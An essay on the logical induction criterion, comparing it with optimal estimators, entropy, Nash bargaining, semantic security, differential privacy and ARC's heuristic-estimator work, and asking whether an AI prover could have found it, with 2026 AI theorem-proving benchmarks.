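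Mathematicians often reason from suppositions that turn out to be impossible. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular, meaning they would lack a certain link to another kind of mathematical object. Now that the theorem has been proved, supposing it false leads to a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, think the earlier answer is more reasonable.

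A logical inductor's answer would be a conditional probability, which is the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false, and some elliptic curve is not modular" divided by the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false". Both prices must approach zero, but that does not determine their ratio. If the second price is 0.1 cents, the conditional probability is 90% when the first price is 0.09 cents and 10% when it is 0.01 cents, a difference of less than a tenth of a cent.

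The answers may well be good before a proof appears, while the theorem is still false in some plausible worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues give this as a reason for optimism but admit they have no guarantee.

*Logical Induction* also cites an argument by Soares and Fallenstein (2015) that this problem matters for making decisions. Suppose a deterministic program chooses among three actions by asking what would happen if it took each one. Its code determines which action it will take, so the suppositions that it takes either of the other two are mathematically false. The program still needs sensible answers about them to choose well.

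Garrabrant has described elsewhere how this can go wrong for an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10. If traders early in the list bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly, the agent takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, it observes nothing that shows those traders to be wrong. The arbitrary order of the traders, which affected only beliefs about undecidable sentences in the earlier example, can cost this agent $5 every time it chooses.

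This objection shows that the criterion, which was only meant to be a standard for beliefs, is incomplete as an account of rational action. Still, a theory of belief is less useful if an agent that relies on it can make such a simple mistake, and later work has tried to fix this.

### A rival from the same year

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel dealt with a similar problem in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), without any days, proofs or traders. In their setting, someone draws a question at random from a known family, and a polynomial-time program must estimate the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, the program might be given the product of two large random primes and have to estimate whether the smaller prime ends in a 7. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

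Large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, each about equally often. If there is no fast way to learn anything about the factors, the optimal estimate for each digit is about 25%. This is the same kind of judgement as Savage's 10% for a distant digit of pi.

A short calculation shows that this standard also rules out profitable betting. Suppose a fast program reads each question and outputs a number S of limited size. For any number t, replacing P with P + tS changes the average squared error by

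−2t · E[S(f − P)] + t² · E[S²],

where E is the average over random questions. If E[S(f − P)] were noticeably different from zero, a small t with the same sign would reduce the error, so P would not be optimal. But S(f − P) is exactly what a bettor gains by buying S shares at price P. An optimal estimator therefore sets prices at which no efficient bettor can expect a noticeable profit.

Two quite different definitions lead to much the same idea, which suggests that the idea is sound. It is also harder to argue that markets and traders are essential to it, since someone who began with squared error, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, could have reached a condition about betting without thinking of a market.

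Kosoy and Appel's estimator runs in polynomial time, whereas a logical inductor over arithmetic must be slower than the traders it withstands. But their guarantee applies only to averages over random questions, not to any single open conjecture. The estimator also does not revise its answers as proofs arrive, so it does not solve the combined problem that Garrabrant's group had been working on. Logical induction has the better claim to be a first adequate standard for that problem, though not for every kind of uncertainty about calculations.

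### From beliefs to choices

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer applied a related idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, such as one between 5 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a distant digit of pi is a 7. Before each choice, it estimates the reward it will get. Efficient programs, which they call hypotheses, recommend options and promise how much reward those options will bring.

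They require two things of a rational agent. In the long run, its estimates must not on average exceed the rewards it receives. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendations. The agent may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards fall short of those promised.

Hypotheses here have much the same role as traders, except that they challenge a choice by promising something better, rather than a price by betting against it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents learn to value bets on random-looking digits at their average reward, so the agent comes to value the ticket at about 10 cents.

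The rule about testing also deals with the choice between $5 and $10. A hypothesis can recommend taking the $10 and promise a reward of $10. An agent that expects only $5 must test this recommendation repeatedly, and each time it receives the promised $10. It then has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, so it cannot keep taking the $5.

Their theory doesn't remove every objection to logical induction. Its requirements, like those of logical induction, concern long-run behaviour, so they don't determine what to choose today. But the theory keeps the idea of an efficient challenger while replacing markets, prices and deductive processes with something better suited to decisions. That is fairly strong evidence that the original criterion was fruitful, and it also suggests that the criterion's clauses suit one problem better than others.

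Garrabrant and colleagues had expected applications in other areas, and proposed using logical inductors in economics and game theory in place of imaginary reasoners who know every logical consequence of their beliefs. They also pointed out that the sentences need not be about mathematics. If some described the pixels of a webcam image and others were statements of arithmetic, one inductor would learn about both.

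Levine discusses a related use in game theory. FairBot is a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read, and it cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A version with limited time either finds the proof or does not, and it cannot act on a statement that is merely likely. Logical induction could supply probabilities for such statements. Levine, writing ten years after the criterion appeared, presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign them.

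## Comparable cases: definitions derived, invented and still missing

How much credit a definition deserves depends partly on how much choice its author had. Some famous definitions are the only ones that satisfy a short list of requirements, so anyone who accepts the list has to accept the definition. In other cases the requirements did not determine a single definition, and somebody had to invent a standard.

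### Entropy and the bargaining solution

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer Claude Shannon wanted to measure how uncertain someone is about which of n events will happen, given their probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ. He set three conditions for such a measure, H:

1. H changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. When all n events are equally likely, H increases with n.
3. Splitting one choice into two successive choices leaves the total uncertainty the same, if each later choice counts in proportion to the chance of having to make it.

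For example, suppose three events have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A fair coin can decide between the first event and the other two. Half the time, a second choice must then decide between those two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The third condition therefore requires

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3).

Shannon proved that the only measures satisfying all three conditions have the form

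H = −K (p₁ log p₁ + ... + pₙ log pₙ),

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. This is entropy. The proof is short. A choice among eight equally likely events amounts to three successive choices between two, so it has three times the uncertainty. Extending this argument, and using the second condition, shows that n equally likely events have uncertainty K log n. For unequal probabilities, imagine six equally likely tickets, three for the first event, two for the second and one for the third. Drawing a ticket directly has uncertainty K log 6. Choosing the event first and then one of its tickets must give the same total, and solving for the first step gives the formula. Continuity extends the result to probabilities that are not fractions.

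John Nash used the same method in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can both gain by agreeing on something, and each possible agreement gives them utilities u₁ and u₂, numbers that measure how much they value it. If they fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂. The possible pairs of utilities form a closed, bounded set without dents, because the two can also agree to draw lots. Nash required four things of the agreement they reach:

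1. No available agreement makes one person better off without making the other worse off.
2. If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
3. Changing the scale on which one person's utility is measured makes no difference.
4. If some of the agreements they rejected become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the agreement that maximizes (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Suppose the two are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One values x dollars at x, and the other, who is more cautious about risk, values them at √x. The rule gives the first person $66.67 and the second $33.33.

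In both cases, a mathematician who had only the list could have found the answer, so most of the creative work went into choosing the conditions. Small changes to the conditions can change the answer. Alfréd Rényi showed in 1961 that if Shannon's third condition covers only independent choices, infinitely many other measures satisfy the list. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with the rule that nobody should lose when the available agreements expand in their favour. The new list also has exactly one solution, but it gives the first person $61.80. Shannon himself wrote that "the real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications", rather than in the theorem.

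Nobody has proved a theorem of this kind about logical induction. The seventeen desiderata can't all be satisfied together, and no known result shows that the two requirements combined in October 2015 lead only to the published criterion. The blog post *My take on agent foundations* (2018) comes closest to claiming one. It argues that the criterion is necessary and sufficient for a reasoner to avoid getting stuck forever in an "epistemic pit", since some trader could exploit any permanent error. But the criterion isn't necessary, because some reasoners that never make an error fail it.

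The same author compares desiderata to data points and a criterion to a hypothesis that fits them, and gives expected utility theory as another example. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximising an expected value. Their axioms imply this result, whereas the desiderata for logical uncertainty only support the criterion, and other criteria might fit them too.

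### Semantic security and differential privacy

Logical induction has more in common with two definitions from computer science, the older of which concerns encryption. By the late 1970s, cryptographers had public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a secret key can read it. They wanted recovering a message from its encrypted form to be infeasible without the secret key.

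That requirement is too weak. Suppose a general sends either "attack" or "retreat", and encrypting the same word always gives the same result. An eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the published key and see which result matches, without breaking the system. Shannon had defined a much stronger requirement, perfect secrecy, in 1949. It requires that the encrypted message reveal nothing, however long the eavesdropper calculates. But no public-key system can achieve this, because someone with unlimited time could work out the secret key from the published one.

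Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali found a standard between the two in 1982, when they were graduate students at Berkeley. Their definition, semantic security, requires that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, she could compute almost as well without seeing it. More exactly, for every efficient program A that sees the encrypted message, there must be an efficient program B that does not see it, such that for any property of the message,

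Pr(A gets the property right) ≤ Pr(B gets it right) + a negligible amount.

"Negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the key's length. The definition rules out every public-key system that always encrypts the same message the same way, so encryption has to involve chance.

The same paper gave an encryption method. The public key is a large number N, the product of two secret primes, together with a number y that is not a square modulo N but passes the standard quick test for squares. For each bit, the sender picks a random r and sends r² modulo N to encrypt a 0, or y × r² modulo N to encrypt a 1. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily tell squares from non-squares. Nobody knows a fast way to do so without them, and the method is secure if none exists. It is inefficient, because with a 1,000-bit N, a 1,000-bit message becomes about a million bits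 long.

Goldwasser and Micali also showed that semantic security follows from a simpler condition, that no efficient eavesdropper can find two messages whose encryptions she can tell apart. Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan later proved that the two conditions are equivalent. Such an equivalence is good evidence that a definition captures something real. Logical induction, by contrast, only loosely resembles rival theories, such as the theory of optimal estimators.

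Differential privacy concerns statistics about people. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it. No useful database can satisfy this. If a reader already knows that a woman is two inches shorter than her country's average, publishing the average reveals her height, even if she was never in the database. Cynthia Dwork proved a general version of this impossibility in 2006.

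That same year, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a different comparison. They compared what happens when a person's data is included with what happens when it is not. A randomised method M satisfies their definition with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

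Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S).

If ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The woman's height can still leak, but her taking part in the survey hardly affects whether it does.

Here too, the construction came in the same paper. It adds random noise to a count before publishing it. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak whose height falls by a constant factor with each step away from the centre. One person can change a count by at most 1, and so can move the centre of the curve by at most 1. If the noise has an average size of 1/ε, that shift changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which completes the proof. With ε at 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which matters little in a survey of a million people.

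Several of the researchers who defined differential privacy in 2006 had been publishing methods that added noise since 2003, with more complicated definitions of privacy. The 2006 definition was partly a cleaner account of something they already knew how to do. The criterion for logical induction likewise kept changing after its first algorithm worked.

In both fields, people had a weak requirement that was easy to state and a strong one that nobody could meet. Cryptographers solved this by limiting the eavesdropper's computing time, much as Garrabrant and colleagues limited the bookie's. Their constructions also came quickly and were fairly simple, so the one-day algorithm of February 2016 is not an anomaly. However, anyone who proposes a definition has a strong reason not to publish it until they can show that something satisfies it. Finding a definition and a construction in the same paper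 is therefore little evidence of which came first or was harder.

### The search for a heuristic estimator

A current project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, resembles work on logical uncertainty before 2016. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked for a theory of the rough arguments mathematicians use when they cannot find a proof.

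The main example is the twin prime conjecture. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, a number that grows without limit. The same argument applied to x and x + 1 wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, although one of the two numbers is always even. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate. For twin primes, the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

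Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, it never gives X a negative estimate.
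- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the arguments leave possible. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule estimates each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2, though the products always add up to 1. A more sophisticated estimator for logic circuits tracks correlations between gates, but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

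This list does not yet define a mathematical problem, because two of its items depend on what makes an argument irrelevant and what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related, and neither idea is defined. Christiano and colleagues also warned that an estimator with all six properties might still be unreasonable. They therefore proposed judging candidates on a large collection of convincing informal arguments, some of which they would keep secret. Secrecy matters because a program could pass any published test by storing the answers, just as a program can pass the original Benford test by printing log10(2).

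Logical induction doesn't solve the problem Christiano and colleagues pose. They point out that a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when shown the argument about independence. It would learn to give weight to such arguments only after observing many of them succeed. They think theories like logical induction may help in judging a proposed estimator.

ARC's later work added requirements and then changed the question. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examined some of the desiderata for logic circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, which is similar to the self-trust of a logical inductor.

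In February 2025 Neyman published a conjecture that ARC had formulated two years earlier. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. To make this precise, Neyman considers reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and say that C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves randomly, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so the chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

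The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program V can check explanations of this coincidence. For every circuit with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size must make V accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice can make V accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts, including people at ARC, think is false.

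This conjecture is precise, but it is only about whether a checker of explanations exists, and it doesn't define a good estimate. The Alignment Research Center then adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes. The obvious way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. Under the principle, some "mechanistic" method can do at least as well in the same time if it is given a short enough explanation of the network's structure.

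ARC's first statement of the principle had an obvious loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. In ARC's example, there is an argument that a network will output 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic method should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason why the other inputs should behave the same way. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, but someone would first have to define "mechanistic" in the principle.

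By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had results on parts of the problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. This goal is clear enough that ARC has set up a public contest to improve on the algorithm. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that somebody has to find and describe. The overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and calls continued failure to find good toy examples "a huge red flag". It also says that nobody has stated a well-defined conjecture for another of ARC's aims, detecting when a network performs well for the wrong reasons.

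The estimator has also changed, from a single estimator in 2022 to a family with one for each computing budget, according to a 2026 comment by someone who had recently returned to ARC. The comment was on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC for over a year and wrote that he never fully understood what Christiano and Xu had in mind. An agreed criterion would have let him check proposals without understanding Christiano and Xu's intuitions.

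Christiano, now back as ARC's executive director, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. In *Returning to ARC* he says these goals depend on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he gives less than even odds. So the person who has worked longest on this problem thinks explanations are more likely to be too hard to find than not to exist. A better definition would not remove that risk, though it might clarify what to search for.

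### Definitions that come out of proofs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as articles in 1963 and 1964, that mathematicians often discover the right definition while trying to prove something. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle does not, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

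One response is to declare that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring and thought it taught mathematicians little. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. Mathematicians can then restrict the theorem to solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Lakatos called a concept that comes from a proof in this way a proof-generated concept.

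ARC's conjecture about coincidences developed similarly. In the first version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 for every input. Neyman explains that this failed because a checker could just try a few inputs, and because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output. Changing the coincidence to a circuit that never outputs a string of zeros removed the first problem but not the second, and switching to reversible circuits appeared to remove both. ARC had also tried a version about counting triangles in networks, which turned out to be true for uninteresting reasons. Neyman says ARC would want to revise the conjecture again if somebody finds another trivial solution.

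The continuity requirement in logical induction also fits Lakatos's account fairly well. Without it, sentences about their own prices refute the claim that some computable market withstands every efficient trader. The requirement comes from the proof, because the fixed-point argument for suitable prices needs continuity. It would be monster-barring if the only reason for it were to exclude the traders that exploit those sentences.

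The history fits Lakatos's account less well. In that account, people accept a proof until a counterexample exposes a hidden assumption. Garrabrant mentions no failed proof in his recollections, and Taylor took continuity from reflective oracles, so the concept came from an earlier proof about a different problem.

If Lakatos is right, the question of whether the definition or the proof was the main achievement is often artificial, because work on each improves the other. But someone needs a conjecture worth proving before a proof can suggest a condition. For logical induction, the conjecture was that one test involving gamblers could enforce both requirements.

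### Whether definitions are the hard part

Some people who work on the theory of agents say that finding definitions is most of their job. Alex Altair, who runs a small research group in this area, describes this work in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Mathematicians usually start from axioms and derive theorems, while scientists start from observations and look for a theory that fits. Altair studies agents, which exist in the real world, but uses almost entirely mathematical methods, and writes that "we're still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". After more than three years, Altair did not yet have a theory with strong claims. In the comments, Altair adds that researchers throw away even more work before reaching a theorem than after.

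*My take on agent foundations* applies this view to logical induction. It treats the criterion as the important part and the algorithm mainly as proof that the criterion can be met. On this view, the algorithm's role is modest but necessary, because a loose collection of desiderata might turn out to be impossible to satisfy.

These statements show how researchers experience the work, but they are weak evidence of where the difficulty lies. People who choose a field without settled definitions will naturally spend their time on definitions. A field can also remain without them because its subject has no neat definition. One critic in the comments on Altair's post suggests that computation, Altair's favourite comparison, may be unusual in having such a clean theory. Another sceptic complains in an unfinished post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, that none of the field's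 progress makes its goal feel any closer.

The comparison with computation also has a historical problem. Altair, who admitted to not being very confident about this, wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Other commenters replied that Turing was trying to solve David Hilbert's decision problem, which asked for a method to determine whether any given logical statement is provable. On their account, Turing needed a definition of "method" to prove that no such method exists, so he had an exact question to work from when defining it. Garrabrant worked from the Benford test and limit coherence in much the same way. Researchers who are still looking for the right objects may lack a question of this kind.

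### Arguing from one success

The critic of Altair's post also raised a selection problem, that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Another commenter replied that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. That is a fair defence of trying, but it doesn't show how often a new definition opens up a field.

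The same problem affects the comparison with cryptography and privacy. Semantic security and differential privacy are famous because so much followed from them, and nobody has counted the proposed definitions that didn't soon lead to a good construction. If 100 groups each proposed a criterion for some vague idea and only five soon found a good construction, historians would write about those five, and the definition would seem to have been the key step in every case.

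In other cases, the definition was the easy part. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether it was possible to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Cryptographers knew what they wanted, but had no convincing way to do arbitrary computations until Craig Gentry found one in 2009. Almost everyone gives the main credit to Gentry's construction.

Inductive coherence, from Garrabrant's own group, is a smaller example. It was also an exact criterion, and an algorithm followed quickly, but it did not cover the digits of pi, and the logical induction criterion soon replaced it. The two criteria were much alike in how quickly an algorithm followed but differed in what else they implied.

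## Whether a prover given only formal requirements could have found it

A prover, human or machine, finds proofs and constructions for problems that somebody else has stated formally. Whether one could have found logical induction depends on how much of the answer was already in the problem statement. It could be given the finished criterion and asked for an algorithm that satisfies it, or given Savage's remark about the digits of pi and asked for a theory. The table lists these two tasks and three others.

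| Task | What the prover receives | What counts as success | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | The logical induction criterion with all its definitions | A program, and a proof that its prices meet the criterion | Whether the criterion is worth meeting |
| Combination | The generalised Benford test and limit coherence | One algorithm, with proofs that it has both properties | Whether these two properties are enough |
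| Full list | Formal versions of desiderata 2 to 11 | One algorithm, with proofs of all ten | Whether each formal version matches the idea behind it |
| Compression | The same ten formal statements | One simple condition that implies them all | What "simple" means |
| Formalisation | The seventeen desiderata in words | A formal problem | Whether it is the right problem |

In early 2016 nobody could have set the construction task, because the criterion did not exist, and nobody had a full set of formal desiderata. Gaifman, Solomonoff and Demski had made some of them exact, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that Savage had stated several formally in 1967, but these versions were for different settings. The combination task was fully formal by then, so the premise that the criterion did not follow from the existing requirements depends mostly on that task.

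### Starting from the criterion

A capable prover would very probably have managed the construction task, because the published construction is short and follows the definition clause by clause.

Garrabrant's first condition, from February 2016, did not yet require continuity, and a prover would have refuted it using a sentence about its own price. A refutation often settles a mathematical question, but Garrabrant needed a better condition. He could have changed the first one in at least two ways, by requiring gamblers to place orders that vary continuously with the price or by requiring them to place orders before seeing the day's price.

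A prover could have helped with this choice, because comparing the two changes is ordinary mathematics once somebody has proposed them. Suppose a market's prices for claims about 3↑ⁿ3 jump between 20.1 and 40.1 cents equally often, in an order that no fast program can predict and that is unrelated to which claims are true. About 30.1% of the claims are true. A gambler who must order before seeing the price trades at 30.1 cents on average and makes nothing, even though the price never settles at the right value, so gamblers no longer enforce the Benford test under that rule. A gambler whose orders vary continuously with the price can still profit by buying near 20 cents and selling near 40.

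### Combining the Benford test with limit coherence

Garrabrant and his colleagues had stated the combination task by October 2015. A prover could have started work on it without any notion of a market, a trader or a good reasoner. By Garrabrant's account, the first algorithm that met both requirements already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. If every solution had those properties, a search for algorithms would have found almost everything of value, whether or not anyone later stated the criterion.

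But the first algorithm was atypical because Garrabrant and Taylor were looking for a market that no continuous gambler could beat. They therefore built in resistance to every such gambler, including the ones that enforce calibration and self-trust. A prover who took a different approach might have found an algorithm with only the two properties in the question.

A simple counterexample shows that those two do not imply the rest. Let κₙ be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent, and n = n". We can alter any algorithm that solves the combination task so that, for every n, it gives 90% to both κₙ and "not κₙ", with all its other probabilities unchanged.

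The altered algorithm still passes the Benford test, because irreducible patterns contain only provable or refutable sentences, and Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes κₙ if all its theorems are true. The algorithm also still has coherent limits, because in the problem from October 2015, converging on a sentence means converging along the versions of it with more and more pairs of "not" in front, and each of those sequences contains at most one altered probability. Yet the algorithm now gives a total probability of 180% to each of infinitely many pairs of contradictory claims.

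A market with these prices for κₙ and "not κₙ" on day n would fail the logical induction criterion. A trader that sells one share of each receives $1.80 and owes $1 in every plausible world, so it gains 80 cents a day.

Nobody would write such an algorithm on purpose, but the Benford algorithm and the Demski prior also did badly outside the tests they were designed for.

The wording of the task matters too. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant lists among the "ugly things" about his original proposal that it assigned a probability to only one sentence each day. Logical inductors can assign a probability to every sentence every day. Suppose someone had adapted the two requirements to this setting in the obvious way, so that the nth sentence must get the right probability on day n, and each sentence's probabilities must settle down to coherent values. A prover could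 then have met both requirements by combining two existing algorithms. On day n, the combined program gives the nth sentence its probability from the Benford algorithm and every earlier sentence its probability from the Demski prior.

This program meets both requirements, but after one day it discards whatever it has learned about a sentence's frequency. The October 2015 version blocks this trick because each sentence gets only one probability. A prover has no reason to avoid such a loophole, so whoever sets the problem has to find it first.

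The case for the prover is better than these examples suggest. The examples are cheats, and under the version of the requirements that blocks the obvious cheat, a prover would have had to find a real method. That method must deal with infinitely many possible failures at once, and a standard way to do this is to list them, give each a weight, and defend against the weighted total. Garrabrant's sleeping experts already worked roughly like this for the Benford test. Adding failures of coherence to the same total requires a common unit for measuring both kinds of failure.

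Money and squared error are both such units. In Kosoy and Appel's theory of optimal estimators, minimising squared error leads to a condition about betting, so a prover could have arrived at something like the trader without starting from Dutch books. Someone could then have asked for the strongest theorem the proof supports, and the answer might well have been the criterion. This is speculation, but each step resembles something researchers had done by 2016.

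A solution that nobody understood, however, would have been worth much less than the published one. The published algorithm is impractical, and later researchers instead took up the idea of a reasoner that no efficient challenger can keep beating. If a prover had returned a thousand pages of code and a valid proof, the researchers at MIRI would have learned that their two requirements were compatible, which was worth knowing because the two had seemed incompatible. But nobody would have learned from it what good reasoning under logical uncertainty is.

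### The longer list and the search for one condition

If someone had stated all seventeen desiderata precisely and given them to a prover, it should have returned a proof that no algorithm meets them all, because Gaifman inductivity conflicts with computability and limit coherence.

A prover could also have listed ways to resolve the conflict between the requirements, such as giving up computability or Gaifman inductivity. It could not have determined which loss matters least, because that depends on what the theory is for. Hutter and colleagues gave up computability, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues kept it. Anyone who asks a prover to satisfy desiderata 2 to 11 has already assumed that Gaifman inductivity must be given up.

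The formal versions of those ten requirements contain many smaller choices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed in 1934 that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems of formal proof. The version that holds for logical inductors, like several of the other formal statements, relies on weights that vary continuously with the prices. Nobody in early 2016 would have written the statements this way, because people learned to do that while working with traders. A prover given the finished versions would have a good chance of finding an algorithm, but only because the list already contains continuity, one of the main ideas in the criterion.

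The compression task has the opposite problem, since some solutions are too easy. A prover could join the ten statements with "and". It could also require that 0 = 1, which implies everything but which no market satisfies, or that the prices be exactly those of the published algorithm. The task must therefore require that the condition be simple and that some program can meet it.

Simplicity is difficult to define here. The criterion fits on one line, but only because "trader" and "exploit" stand for long definitions. The ten statements would also fit on one line if we called a market "good" when it satisfied them all. A fairer comparison includes the definitions. In *Logical Induction*, the criterion and its definitions take up about seven pages and the properties about 28, including examples and discussion in both cases. The criterion is still much shorter, though page counts are a crude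 measure and the statements of the properties use some of the same definitions.

A stricter version of the task would give the prover only limit coherence and the requirement about statistical patterns, and ask for a condition that implies both. A judge would count how many of the other eight properties follow from that condition. Joining the two requirements with "and" would score poorly, because the algorithm with the two 90% probabilities meets both and fails approximate coherence. The logical induction criterion would get all eight. This scoring would make part of the search for a good definition a formal problem, since each implication is something to prove or refute. Shannon's and Nash's requirements needed no scoring, because each list left essentially one answer.

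Somebody would still have to write the eight hidden statements in advance, without thinking in terms of traders. If the statements were badly chosen, a high score would mean little.

### Turning words into a formal problem

Garrabrant and colleagues' desideratum about statistical patterns requires assigning probabilities according to how often "similar claims are true". Defining "similar" is the hard part. The claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7 resembles other claims that a digit of pi is a 7, about a tenth of which seem to be true. It also resembles other claims of the same length in the notation of arithmetic, and claims that a digit of pi is not a 7, about nine tenths of which seem to be true.

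The generalised Benford test relies on a definition of an irreducible pattern that nobody could have deduced from Savage's example. Other formal versions are possible, and Garrabrant and his colleagues tried more than one. A proof cannot settle whether a formal version captures what Savage meant, so the success of a formalisation can't be checked mechanically. People have to judge it by reading the result or waiting to see what follows from it.

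Computers can already do an easier kind of formalisation, in which every word of the problem has an accepted definition. One example is *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI. Its problems are 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Fifty of the statements came from an existing library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the rest, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, read each translation to check that it matched the original.

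Even here, someone had to choose how to state the problems. One problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A loosely worded formal version could accept "the smallest number that works" as the answer. Epoch AI avoided this by writing three conjectures, one for each possible value.

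The words in Erdős's problem, such as "point" and "colour", are easy to formalize, so success with them is weak evidence that a machine could have turned "similar claims" or "good reasoner" into mathematics.

### What AI systems have proved

AI systems made rapid progress in 2026 on problems that somebody had already stated. Some of the results were checked much more than others.

The Erdős benchmark has the clearest rules. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). For each conjecture, a model gets $300 of computing, 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, accepts an answer only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture or its negation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model that September,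 settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%.

Within two months of that first test, the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17. Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and many of the 17 came from a single release by OpenAI.

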